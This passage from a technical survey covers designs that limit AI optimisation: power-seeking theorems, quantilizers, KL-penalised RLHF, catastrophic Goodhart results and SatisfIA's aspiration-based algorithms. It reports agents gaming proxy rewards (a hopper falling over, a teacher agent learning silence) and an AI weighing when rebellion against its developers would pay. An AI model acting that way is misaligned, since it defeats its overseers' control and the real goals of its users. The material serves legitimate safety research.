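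Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. An agent that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3 has an even chance of getting the one worth 10 or the one worth 5.

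| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |

Two of the six orderings favour survival, four give a tie, and none favours death, so on average the agent survives with probability $(1 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12)/6 = 2/3$.

To state the theorem, let $A$ be the smaller set of outcomes (here, death) and $B$ the larger (the cherry and the apple). Let $\theta$ be the agent's goal, which in this case is one assignment of values to outcomes, and $p(B \mid \theta)$ the probability that an agent with that goal chooses something in $B$. A rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, whenever a goal makes it favour $A$, there are $n$ rearrangements of that goal that make it favour $B$, and no two rearrangements give the same result.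 Turner and Tadepalli prove that among all the rearrangements $\theta'$ of any goal,

$$\#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\} \;\geq\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') < p(A \mid \theta')\}.$$

The proof matches every goal that favours $A$ with $n$ goals of its own that favour $B$, so at least $n$ times as many goals favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the Pac-Man example $n$ is 2, because the value of death can be swapped with the value of either fruit. The satisficer meets the condition, since two orderings strictly favour survival and none favour death. According to a caption in the paper, two-thirds of the orderings strictly favour survival under every rule illustrated, but for the satisficer only a third do. This doesn't affect the theorem, which allows ties.

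A maximiser in the same game survives under four of the six orderings, so its average survival rate is also 2/3. The average is the same for an agent that picks the worst outcome and for one that ignores its goal and picks at random. Any rule that depends only on the values and always picks one of the three outcomes must give the same average, because each outcome has each value equally often over the six orderings. If going right led to a hundred outcomes, the average would be 100/101. Lowering an agent's ambitions does not change this average, which depends only on how many outcomes lie on each side.

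A rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it, but such a rule has few uses. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks. They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple and collects treasure. An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, whatever the reward. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms is more retargetable, because it will stay for the key in the first room if keys are worth more than swords and leave to find a sword if swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that applying this to real agents that seek power over people is speculation.

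### What counting can show

An agent choosing at random also "tends to seek power", which suggests that the phrase has a weak sense in the theorem. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such results do not support the fear that AI will disempower humanity. He focuses on the 2021 theorem but thinks many of his criticisms apply to its successors.

Thorstad argues that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would want power enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. The 2021 theorem shows at most that agents tend to avoid being shut down, which an agent could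 do because it wants to save the whales.

Thorstad also asks what happens if designers change the number of outcomes. In the 2021 model, shutdown is a single state that leads to no other state, and agents with most goals avoid it because it leaves them so few options. Suppose designers replace it with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there, which seems to solve the problem easily. But if a sophisticated agent would recognise that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. The Pac-Man result has the same weakness. If there were three ghosts and the designers counted death by each as a separate outcome, the average chance of survival would drop from 2/3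 to 2/5, though nothing that matters to Pac-Man would have changed.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime. Similarly, if training usually teaches an agent to stock a pantry, the agent is less likely to value an empty pantry than a full one. The strength of this objection depends on how good the training is. Treating all the rearrangements as equally likely is more reasonable if designers know almost nothing about the goal that training has produced.

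In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and finds that rationality still makes some choices more likely than others. The agent will be biased towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards "choices which afford more choices later on". *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on instrumental convergence for part of its argument, quotes this third bias but concedes that the size of such biases is an open question. According to Thorstad, Gallow doubts that the preference for options would lead to disempowering people, because a world without them has fewer agents to interact with and may therefore offer fewer options.

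Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is less sceptical. He notes that Gallow and Thorstad mostly point out gaps in the case for power-seeking, without claiming to show that agents will not seek power. He defines power in several ways and proves that, under each definition, power is useful for most randomly generated goals. But he proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options, so an observer who knows only that an agent favours power often can't predict what it will do. Prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

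Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility, so his results don't apply directly to satisficers. A satisficer that can already reach its threshold gains nothing from more power, but the threshold alone would not stop it from taking more. Similarly, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem removes one reason to think that a satisficer must be safer than a maximiser, but it doesn't give the probability that a satisficer will seek power.

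### Giving an AI enough of what it wants

Most of these designs assume that people can choose an agent's goal, but training may leave an AI with wants that nobody intended. A 2026 proposal is that developers should find out which of these wants are easy to satisfy, and satisfy them. In the proposal's analogy, hunger makes people lie and steal when they can't get food any other way, but it is compatible with being a good person as long as there is enough to eat.

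The main example is an AI that wants a high score for its work. Developers could give it the highest possible score after every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and perhaps add a small bonus for good work. Some AIs might want the score to be used in an actual training update. For these, developers could compute the update but never deploy the resulting model.

To find out how much is enough, they would offer the AI choices between a certain reward and a gamble. If it always refuses to risk the certain reward for the chance of more, they have reached something like its aspiration level. An AI that is receiving 99% of what it could ever want has little to gain from rebellion. If failure would leave it with nothing, it should rebel only when its chance of success is greater than

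$$0.99 \times c,$$

where $c$ is the probability, in its own estimation, that the developers will keep their promise. At $c = 0.9$ it would need a better than 89% chance of success. If it expected to receive only a fifth of what it wanted by cooperating, a 21% chance would be enough.

The proposal could fail in many ways, as its author acknowledges. The AI may not believe the promise, since developers control so much of what it knows, and an AI that doubts whether it has received its reward is in much the same position as Bostrom's paperclip maker. It may become lazy once it has what it wants. Training it to work harder might make it want more, so that the old reward no longer satisfied it. It may also be unwilling to reveal its wants, or have none. When the author tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, though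 in one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

A more serious problem is that some of the AI's desires may be hard to satisfy. Suppose 90% of its motivation is a desire for high scores and 10% is a desire for long-term power. If developers satisfy the first desire, the second may determine nearly everything the AI does. Developers would need some confidence that the AI had no such ambitions, and gaining that confidence is much harder than finding a reward the AI likes.

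The author therefore recommends the method mainly for early AIs that mostly want to help and could not yet take control, but whose desire for high scores makes their safety research careless or dishonest. It would not restrain a vastly more powerful AI. An AI that was 99.9% sure a rebellion would succeed would calculate that it was better off rebelling, even if it trusted its developers completely.

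## Limiting how far a system departs from familiar behaviour

When several actions pass a threshold, the quantilizer picks one of them at random. Jessica Taylor set out the design in 2015 and published it as a paper in 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper*, which describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing.

### How a quantilizer chooses

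The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps them from the top down until their base probabilities add up to a fraction $q$. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action would take the total past $q$, the quantilizer counts only the part of its probability needed to reach $q$.

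Suppose the pantry system has data on how often similar families place each of four kinds of order. It ranks the orders by weight, its proxy for success, and uses $q = 0.1$.

| Order | Weight | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the savings spent on flour | 900 kg | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Bulk order of rice and tins | 40 kg | 0.049 | 0.49 |
| Large weekly shop | 25 kg | 0.25 | 0.5 |
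| Usual weekly shop | 15 kg | 0.70 | 0 |

The first two orders use up 0.05 of the 0.1, so half of the quantilizer's choices come from the large weekly shop. A maximiser would buy the flour every time, but the quantilizer buys it one time in a hundred, which is still ten times as often as a family would.

No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, as Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows. Write $D(a)$ for the base probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ for the quantilizer's probability, and $c(a)$ for the harm the action does, which may be zero but not negative. Since $Q(a) \leq D(a)/q$ for every action,

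$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The method's main attraction is that designers do not have to describe the harms they want to avoid, because the proof uses no information about the harm function $c$.

If $q = 0.01$ and the base distribution has an expected harm of $10^{-6}$, for example from a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster with a harm of 1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $100 \times 10^{-6}$, or one in ten thousand. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%.

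No other method gives more utility for the same guarantee. If a method makes even one action more than $1/q$ times as likely, the guarantee fails, because all the harm might lie in that action. Combining imitation with optimisation is no safer if the agent always chooses a single best action. Carey notes that agents that maximise a weighted sum of the two do this when the range of actions is continuous. Each exact action then has a base probability of zero, so choosing one with certainty could do unlimited harm.

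Quantilizing also weakens the argument that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. MIRI points out that maximising is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people almost never hand a job to a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, even if the plan scores well. But Turner and Tadepalli's result on power-seeking does cover some quantilizers.

### What the guarantee assumes

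The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution's chance of disaster is much smaller than $q$. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the problems of agents that are part of the world they act on, compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely to be safe even though nobody has inspected the apples. But suppose there are a thousand apples and the rotten one looks best. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top ten will choose it one time in ten. If the ten best-looking apples are all rotten, it will always choose a rotten one. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a sufficiently safe base distribution would come from.

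The base distribution also has to contain good actions. A quantilizer never takes an action with zero probability in the base distribution, and it seldom takes one that is extremely rare there. If only one person in a billion would think of the plan that cures a disease, $q$ has to be roughly one in a billion before the quantilizer is likely to choose it. The harm bound is then a billion times the base level, which is no protection. The method therefore suits jobs where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

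Repeated choices are a greater difficulty. Suppose a disaster requires the same unusual action three times in a row, and people take this action 1% of the time, independently at each step. Their chance of disaster is one in a million. If the action scores highest at every step, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ takes it every time and the disaster is certain. Each choice can multiply the probability by $1/q$, or 100 here, so separate draws over $n$ steps can raise the bound to $(1/q)^n$ times the base harm.

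The designer can avoid this multiplication by ranking whole plans and drawing only once. The bound is then $1/q$ again, but the agent gets the improvement from only one selection over the entire job. The bound also doesn't multiply when the harm at each step depends only on that step's action, because the total harm is then a sum and the ordinary bound applies to each term. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to problems with many steps, assuming that the harms are independent. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so computing a quantilizer's behaviour is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The assumption matters more than the algorithm, though, because it fails for the many disasters that require a combination of individually harmless steps.

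### When quantilizing beats imitation

A designer with a trustworthy base distribution could have the system imitate it, which is quantilizing with $q = 1$. The case for a lower $q$ depends on how much the proxy score improves and how much undetected harm the base distribution contains.

Carey divides an action's true value into the proxy $U$ and everything the proxy leaves out. Suppose that what it leaves out can only be bad, and that it costs the demonstrators at most $k$ on average. The guaranteed values are

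$$\text{imitation: } E_D[U] - k, \qquad \text{quantilizer: } E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

If the demonstrators' proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, imitation has an average score of 50, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has 95, and one with $q = 0.01$ has 99.5. With a hidden cost of $k = 1$, their guarantees are 49, 85 and −0.5. Moderate selection is best here, because going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds only 4.5 points to the score but multiplies the possible hidden loss by ten. With $k = 10$, the guarantees are 40, −5 and −900.5. These are worst cases, and a quantilizer may do much better in practice.

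The analysis changes if the proxy can also miss large benefits. The demonstrators' average may be acceptable only because they occasionally do something enormously valuable that the proxy does not record, and a quantilizer might stop doing it. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If losses are limited but gains are not, either imitation or full optimisation gives the best guarantee, and nothing in between does.

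Quantilizing may not suit a general AI. In a 2019 forum post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a fully general, autonomous task is best modelled as having unlimited gains and losses, because even a demonstrator's actions could have complex effects far into the future. He thinks quantilizing could work for narrower tasks where a small improvement on human performance is enough, provided that the demonstrations or the proxy include everything important.

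Carey also tested the method on three games, replacing the true objective with a misleading proxy in two of them. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and an agent that optimised it stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. In Hopper, a simulated robot that should have moved forward learned to lean forward and fall over. In Video Pinball, the agent scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating and penalised. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human play with the best proxy scores and did better than the optimiser in all three games.

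The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. With $q = 0.01$, quantilizing was substantially better in Hopper, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says that quantilizing outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the optimiser is the only baseline it beat in all three. The theoretical guarantee applied only in Pinball, one of the two games where the imitator did better. Carey points out that his agents had only a sample of human games and learned to copy the best of them imperfectly. The experiments support moderate optimisation over full optimisation, but give little reason to prefer it to copying people.

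### Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties

*Quantilization*, a reference page on an AI safety forum, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But something similar is easy to do with language models, because a program can sample from them repeatedly. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ replies, a second model scores them, and the system outputs the highest-scoring one. The second model is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people would prefer.

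Best-of-$n$ sampling has a harm bound like the quantilizer's. The system can output a reply only if it appears among the $n$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance that a single sample produces it. Expected harm is therefore at most $n$ times that of the original model. With $n = 100$ the bound is the same as for $q = 0.01$, but the selection is less strict, because there is only a 63% chance that a sample of 100 includes anything from the top 1%. Generating 1,000 replies and picking at random from the best ten would be closer to a true quantilizer. Both methods have the problem of repeated choices in a conversation with many replies.

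The other method changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce replies that a reward model scores highly, and subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this training. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the trained model produces reply $x$, and $\pi_0(x)$ is the reference model's probability, this is

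$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The ratio measures how many times more likely a reply has become, and the divergence is the average of its natural logarithm over the trained model's replies, measured in nats. Identical models have a divergence of zero. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes nearly everything it might do 100 times more likely, so its divergence from the base distribution is about $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. If the trained model might produce something the reference model never would, the divergence is infinite.

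Training then looks for the model that maximises $E_\pi[U] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $U$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which treats this as the standard objective, derives the solution by setting the derivative for each $\pi(x)$ to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. The result is

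$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{U(x)/\beta}.$$

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. With $\beta = 1$, if one reply scores five points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 148. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

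A quantilizer multiplies the probability of any action by at most $1/q$, however high its score, but under this formula a high enough score can make an action likely however improbable it was under the reference model. A small divergence means that the model has changed little on average, but the probability of a rare action may still have changed greatly. Suppose the reference model produces a certain disastrous reply once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The reply has become 10,000 times likelier, yet the divergence is only 0.08 nats, because the model behaves almost as before in the other 99% of cases. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence more than fifty times larger, but would produce the reply at most once in ten thousand times.

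### Proxy errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how badly this can turn out. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a reply and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that $X$ exceeds $x$, multiplied by $e^{tx}$, goes to infinity as $x$ grows, for every positive $t$. Extreme errors are then much more common than under a bell curve.

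If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. Kwa and colleagues construct such a model by choosing a very high reward $t$ and raising the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, for some fixed number $c$. This adds about $c$ or more to the average reward. As $t$ increases, replies that exceed it become rarer but have higher rewards, so the average stays high while the divergence shrinks.

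For example, suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Rewards above a million then occur once in $10^{18}$ replies. Raising their frequency to one reply in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward but only about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, a light tail, the same change would add about 10 nats, and using a larger $t$ to get the same gain in average reward would not reduce the divergence.

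The other 99,999 replies in 100,000 are the same as before. If true value is light-tailed, its average is no higher than the reference model's, even though the average reward is enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the theorem shows only that optimisation achieves nothing useful. Any real damage would depend on what the rare replies do.

Methods that don't use KL divergence can have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that acts as before but keeps only results with a reward above a threshold, which they say could represent a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions. It could also represent a quantilizer. Suppose the error in the reward is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted results returns to what it was with no threshold, because nearly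 all of them pass due to a large error. A moderate threshold is safer than a high one, but people who want a capable satisficer will be tempted to set it high.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, a weak enough penalty makes true value arbitrarily high. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separately proves a similar result, that whether pursuing a measure damages the goal depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between them.

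Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models to see which case applies in practice. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts by a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but producing the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is some evidence that these reward models were light-tailed, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

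The theorem also shows only that bad solutions exist. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training would let both reward and divergence grow, which could leave true value high. A cap on the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can cause problems where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. With capped rewards, a trading system would be penalised no more for losing everything than for losing slightly more than the cap.

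Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that the KL penalty will work either, because errors and true value are probably not independent. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against a learned reward first improves true quality and then reduces it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that replies with large errors tend to have features people dislike. If so, the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

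### Reference models that only imitate

The reference model is usually a learned imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such an imitation without staying close to the people being imitated.

The divergence is asymmetric. Training penalises an imitator heavily for giving almost no probability to something people do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. If people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a one-in-a-million chance, the imitator is still an excellent model of people. Yet an agent that always takes that action has a divergence of only 13.8 nats from the imitator, while its divergence from people is infinite.

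Cohen and colleagues show that a careful imitator must give some probability to people pursuing the reward after a new event. Their theoretical imitator gives every computable hypothesis about human behaviour a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit in the program needed to describe it. For every hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then predicts that people will pursue the reward. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Data from before the event can't reduce this ratio, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until then.

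An agent can therefore wait for something new to happen and then pursue a nearly optimal plan, diverging from familiar behaviour by about 14 nats in this example, however long the plan lasts. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

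The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody could build, so Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment with a real one, the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each conversation had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

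The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student replied with silence too, and the reward model rated each silent reply as neutral, worth 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. They used most of their budget at the start, because Mixtral predicted more silence once both sides had been silent for a while. Agents with 10 nats managed this only some of the time. Keeping the same budget for longer conversations did not make silence less common.

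Ten nats would be a fair measure of the distance from people only if real teachers behaved this way in roughly one conversation in 22,000 ($e^{10}$ is about 22,000), which Cohen and colleagues find implausible. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the teachers' behaviour and rated the untrained Mixtral above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The experiment confirms that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern with only a small measured divergence. The harm was limited to a teacher being rude, and the experiment does not test the claim that the plans with the highest reward are themselves simple.

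A quantilizer that used the same imitator as its base distribution would face a milder version of the problem. If it drew whole conversations with $q = 0.01$, a pattern that the imitator produces with probability one in a million could occur with probability at most one in ten thousand, whereas a budget of 20 nats could make it certain. But the quantilizer could still make mistakes up to 100 times as likely, including both the imitator's mistakes and people's own.

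Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models assign an action probabilities of 10%, 8% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is in the set, an agent within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the trusted person, so it will never do anything the person would never do.

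The requests for help become rarer over time, because the cubed probability of a request, summed over all steps, is finite. However, nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to this imitator. Using several ordinary models instead of the full set might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all fail to account for the same thing. They also accept that any method that keeps an agent close to human behaviour limits how far it can surpass people, and they expect theirs to allow only "decently-superhuman" performance.

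## Goals set as a range to be met

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep a system close to a model of what people do, so they need a good model. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues at SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, instead limit the goal and never ask the system to maximise anything. For example, they would tell a climate-managing AI to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP.

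A goal of stocking at least 40 kilograms of food allows a satisficer to stock 900, but a goal of stocking 38 to 42 kilograms does not. The range applies to the expected total, which makes the design easy to analyse, but the average can fall within the range even when some possible outcomes are very bad.

### The algorithm for one quantity

*[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* starts with an aspiration that is a single number. In its example, a household sends its AI butler shopping for apples about once a week. The household eats 21 a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so when it has $x$ apples left, it asks for $21 + (5 - x)$. The butler's world model gives the probability of each result of each action.

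An easy but terrible way for an agent to get the right average is to choose at random between extremes. Suppose it could achieve any expected total from 0 to 20 and its aspiration is 7. It could maximise the total with probability 35% and minimise it otherwise. An agent that used this method to restore the Earth's average temperature would choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

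The project's algorithm looks for more moderate actions. Suppose the pantry system has to add 7 kilograms of food, and can order from a corner shop or from a wholesaler with a large minimum order. For each choice, the algorithm works out the lowest and highest expected totals possible, given everything the system could do afterwards, and then sets a target as close to 7 kilograms as those limits allow.

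| Choice | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner shop | 0 kg | 6 kg | 6 kg |
| Wholesaler | 8 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |

Next, the system picks one action with a target no higher than the aspiration $E$ and one with a target no lower. If the two targets are $E^-$ and $E^+$, it takes the second action with probability

$$p = \frac{E - E^-}{E^+ - E^-} = \frac{7 - 6}{8 - 6} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

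So the system tosses a coin, and the targets average 7. If there were also a supermarket that allowed anything from 3 to 12 kilograms, the supermarket's target would be exactly 7 and the system could go there without tossing a coin.

After acting, the system needs a new target for the situation it finds itself in. Let $\underline{Q}$ and $\overline{Q}$ be the lowest and highest expected totals that the chosen action $a$ allowed, and $\underline{V}(s')$ and $\overline{V}(s')$ the lowest and highest still possible in the new state $s'$. The system works out how far up the old range its target was, and takes the same relative position in the new one:

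$$\lambda = \frac{E(a) - \underline{Q}}{\overline{Q} - \underline{Q}}, \qquad E(s') = \underline{V}(s') + \lambda\,\bigl(\overline{V}(s') - \underline{V}(s')\bigr).$$

Suppose the butler wants 2.5 apples on average and takes a bus that reaches the market in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three, so its expected total can be anywhere from 2 to 4, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the butler arrives in time, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this target by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. If it arrives too late, its target is 0. The overall average is $\tfrac23(3.75) + \tfrac13(0) = 2.5$.

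Subtracting what the agent has already received from its target would not always work. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* gives a case where an agent aims for 10 and its first action brings either 15 or 1, with equal probability. After receiving 1, it collects another 9 and finishes with 10. After receiving 15, it cannot give any back, so its average total across the two outcomes is 12.5. Rescaling accounts for both outcomes in advance, and can offset an unavoidable excess after one by lowering the target after the other.

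If the model's probabilities are correct and the aspiration lies between the lowest and highest totals possible at the start, the expected total equals the aspiration. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. When nothing remains, the only possible target is 0, and the agent meets it. At every earlier step, the mixing probability makes the actions' targets average to the current aspiration, and rescaling preserves averages because it is linear.

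But this guarantee does not make the agent moderate. In the pantry example, the corner shop allows at most 6 kilograms, so a system that goes there must then get as much as it can, while one that goes to the wholesaler must get as little as it can. Whenever neither action's range contains the aspiration, the algorithm chooses between maximising and minimising for the rest of the task. This is harmless with groceries, but in a climate system it could mean a less extreme version of the choice between an ice age and a greenhouse climate.

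An exact target can also lead to deliberate failure. A butler with a target of 2.5 apples a week on average may walk to the market, where it can always get three apples, with probability 5/6 and otherwise stay at home. The household then gets nothing one week in six on average, because three apples every week would exceed the target. If the target were between 2 and 4 apples on average, buying three every week would also be acceptable. The algorithm extends to such ranges by giving every action a target range no wider than the current one, and a similar proof shows that the expected total will fall within the range.

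### Several quantities at once

Few real tasks concern a single quantity. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to any number of them. Their shopping example is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. With $o$ oranges, $a$ apples and a total cost of $c$, the acceptable results are those with

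$$o, a \geq 0, \qquad c \leq o + a = 10.$$

The user doesn't have to say how many euros an apple is worth, because the description of acceptable results already includes any trade-offs. The set of acceptable results must be convex, meaning any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable.

The possible expected totals form an interval when there is one quantity and a polygon when there are two. The polygon may have many corners, and tracking such shapes soon takes too much computation. Dima and colleagues therefore use a simpler shape inside the full one. For two quantities, they choose three complete plans whose expected totals form a triangle around an acceptable point. Three quantities require four plans, whose totals form a tetrahedron, and $d$ quantities require $d + 1$ plans. The agent can reach any point inside the shape by mixing the plans.

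At each step, the agent first chooses an action by any method the designer likes. It also chooses one action in the direction of each corner, to balance the first. For each action, it moves a copy of its aspiration set into the region that the action allows, and shrinks the copy if it does not fit. It then looks for probabilities for these actions that make the first as likely as possible while keeping the mixture inside the original set. If the first action would bring too many apples, an action that brings too few gets enough probability to balance it.

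Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals will fall within the aspiration set whenever this is possible. They assume that the agent has a correct model with finitely many states and actions, always knows which state it is in, and can never return to a state it has left. The last condition is easy to meet by including the time in the description of each state.

The agent does most of the computing before it starts. The computation needed to evaluate each reference plan is proportional to the number of possible transitions, where a transition is a state, an action and a state that might follow. After that, each decision takes time proportional to the number of actions, however many states there are. If the aspiration set is a simple shape like a triangle or tetrahedron, the time per decision grows with the fourth power of the number of quantities.

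There is no proven limit on how long it takes to find suitable reference plans. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the average number of attempts is proportional to the number of quantities, $d$. They tested this on random problems with one to eight quantities, 1,000 times for each number, and the average was always below $2d + 1$, which is 17 attempts for eight quantities.

The number of transitions is a more serious obstacle. The test problems had only two actions per state and two possible results per action, but that gives $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible end states after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty. Keeping the running time proportional to the size of the problem is little help when the problem grows this fast. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches a way to divide a task into levels. The top level would decide to buy six apples from a certain merchant,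 and a lower level would work out how to do so without waiting more than five minutes. The guarantee would then depend on how accurately the simplified model at the top represents what the lower levels can do.

### Using the freedom that is left

An agent with a range to meet, like Armstrong's agent with the button and the cream cheese, usually has many acceptable plans. The project's central idea is to choose among these plans by explicit safety criteria.

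One criterion is low variance. The butler that walks to the market five times in six and the butler that takes the bus both bring home 2.5 apples on average. The walking butler returns with either three apples or none, for a variance of 1.25, while the one that takes the bus sometimes returns with six, for a variance of 4.25. A preference for low variance would favour walking. It would also count heavily against long shots that a range for the expected total allows, such as a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips.

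Other criteria concern what the agent does to its surroundings. It could prefer plans that leave the world much as they found it, or plans close to the default behaviour that another system has learned from people. Dima and colleagues also propose a measure called disordering potential, which is how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. For a state $s$ it is

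$$H(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{H(s,a)},$$

where $H(s,a)$ combines the uncertainty about the next state after action $a$ with the average disordering potential of the states that may follow. At the end of the task $H$ is zero. A state with eight actions that each lead to a different certain ending has a potential of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, and a state with only one possible future has a potential of 0.

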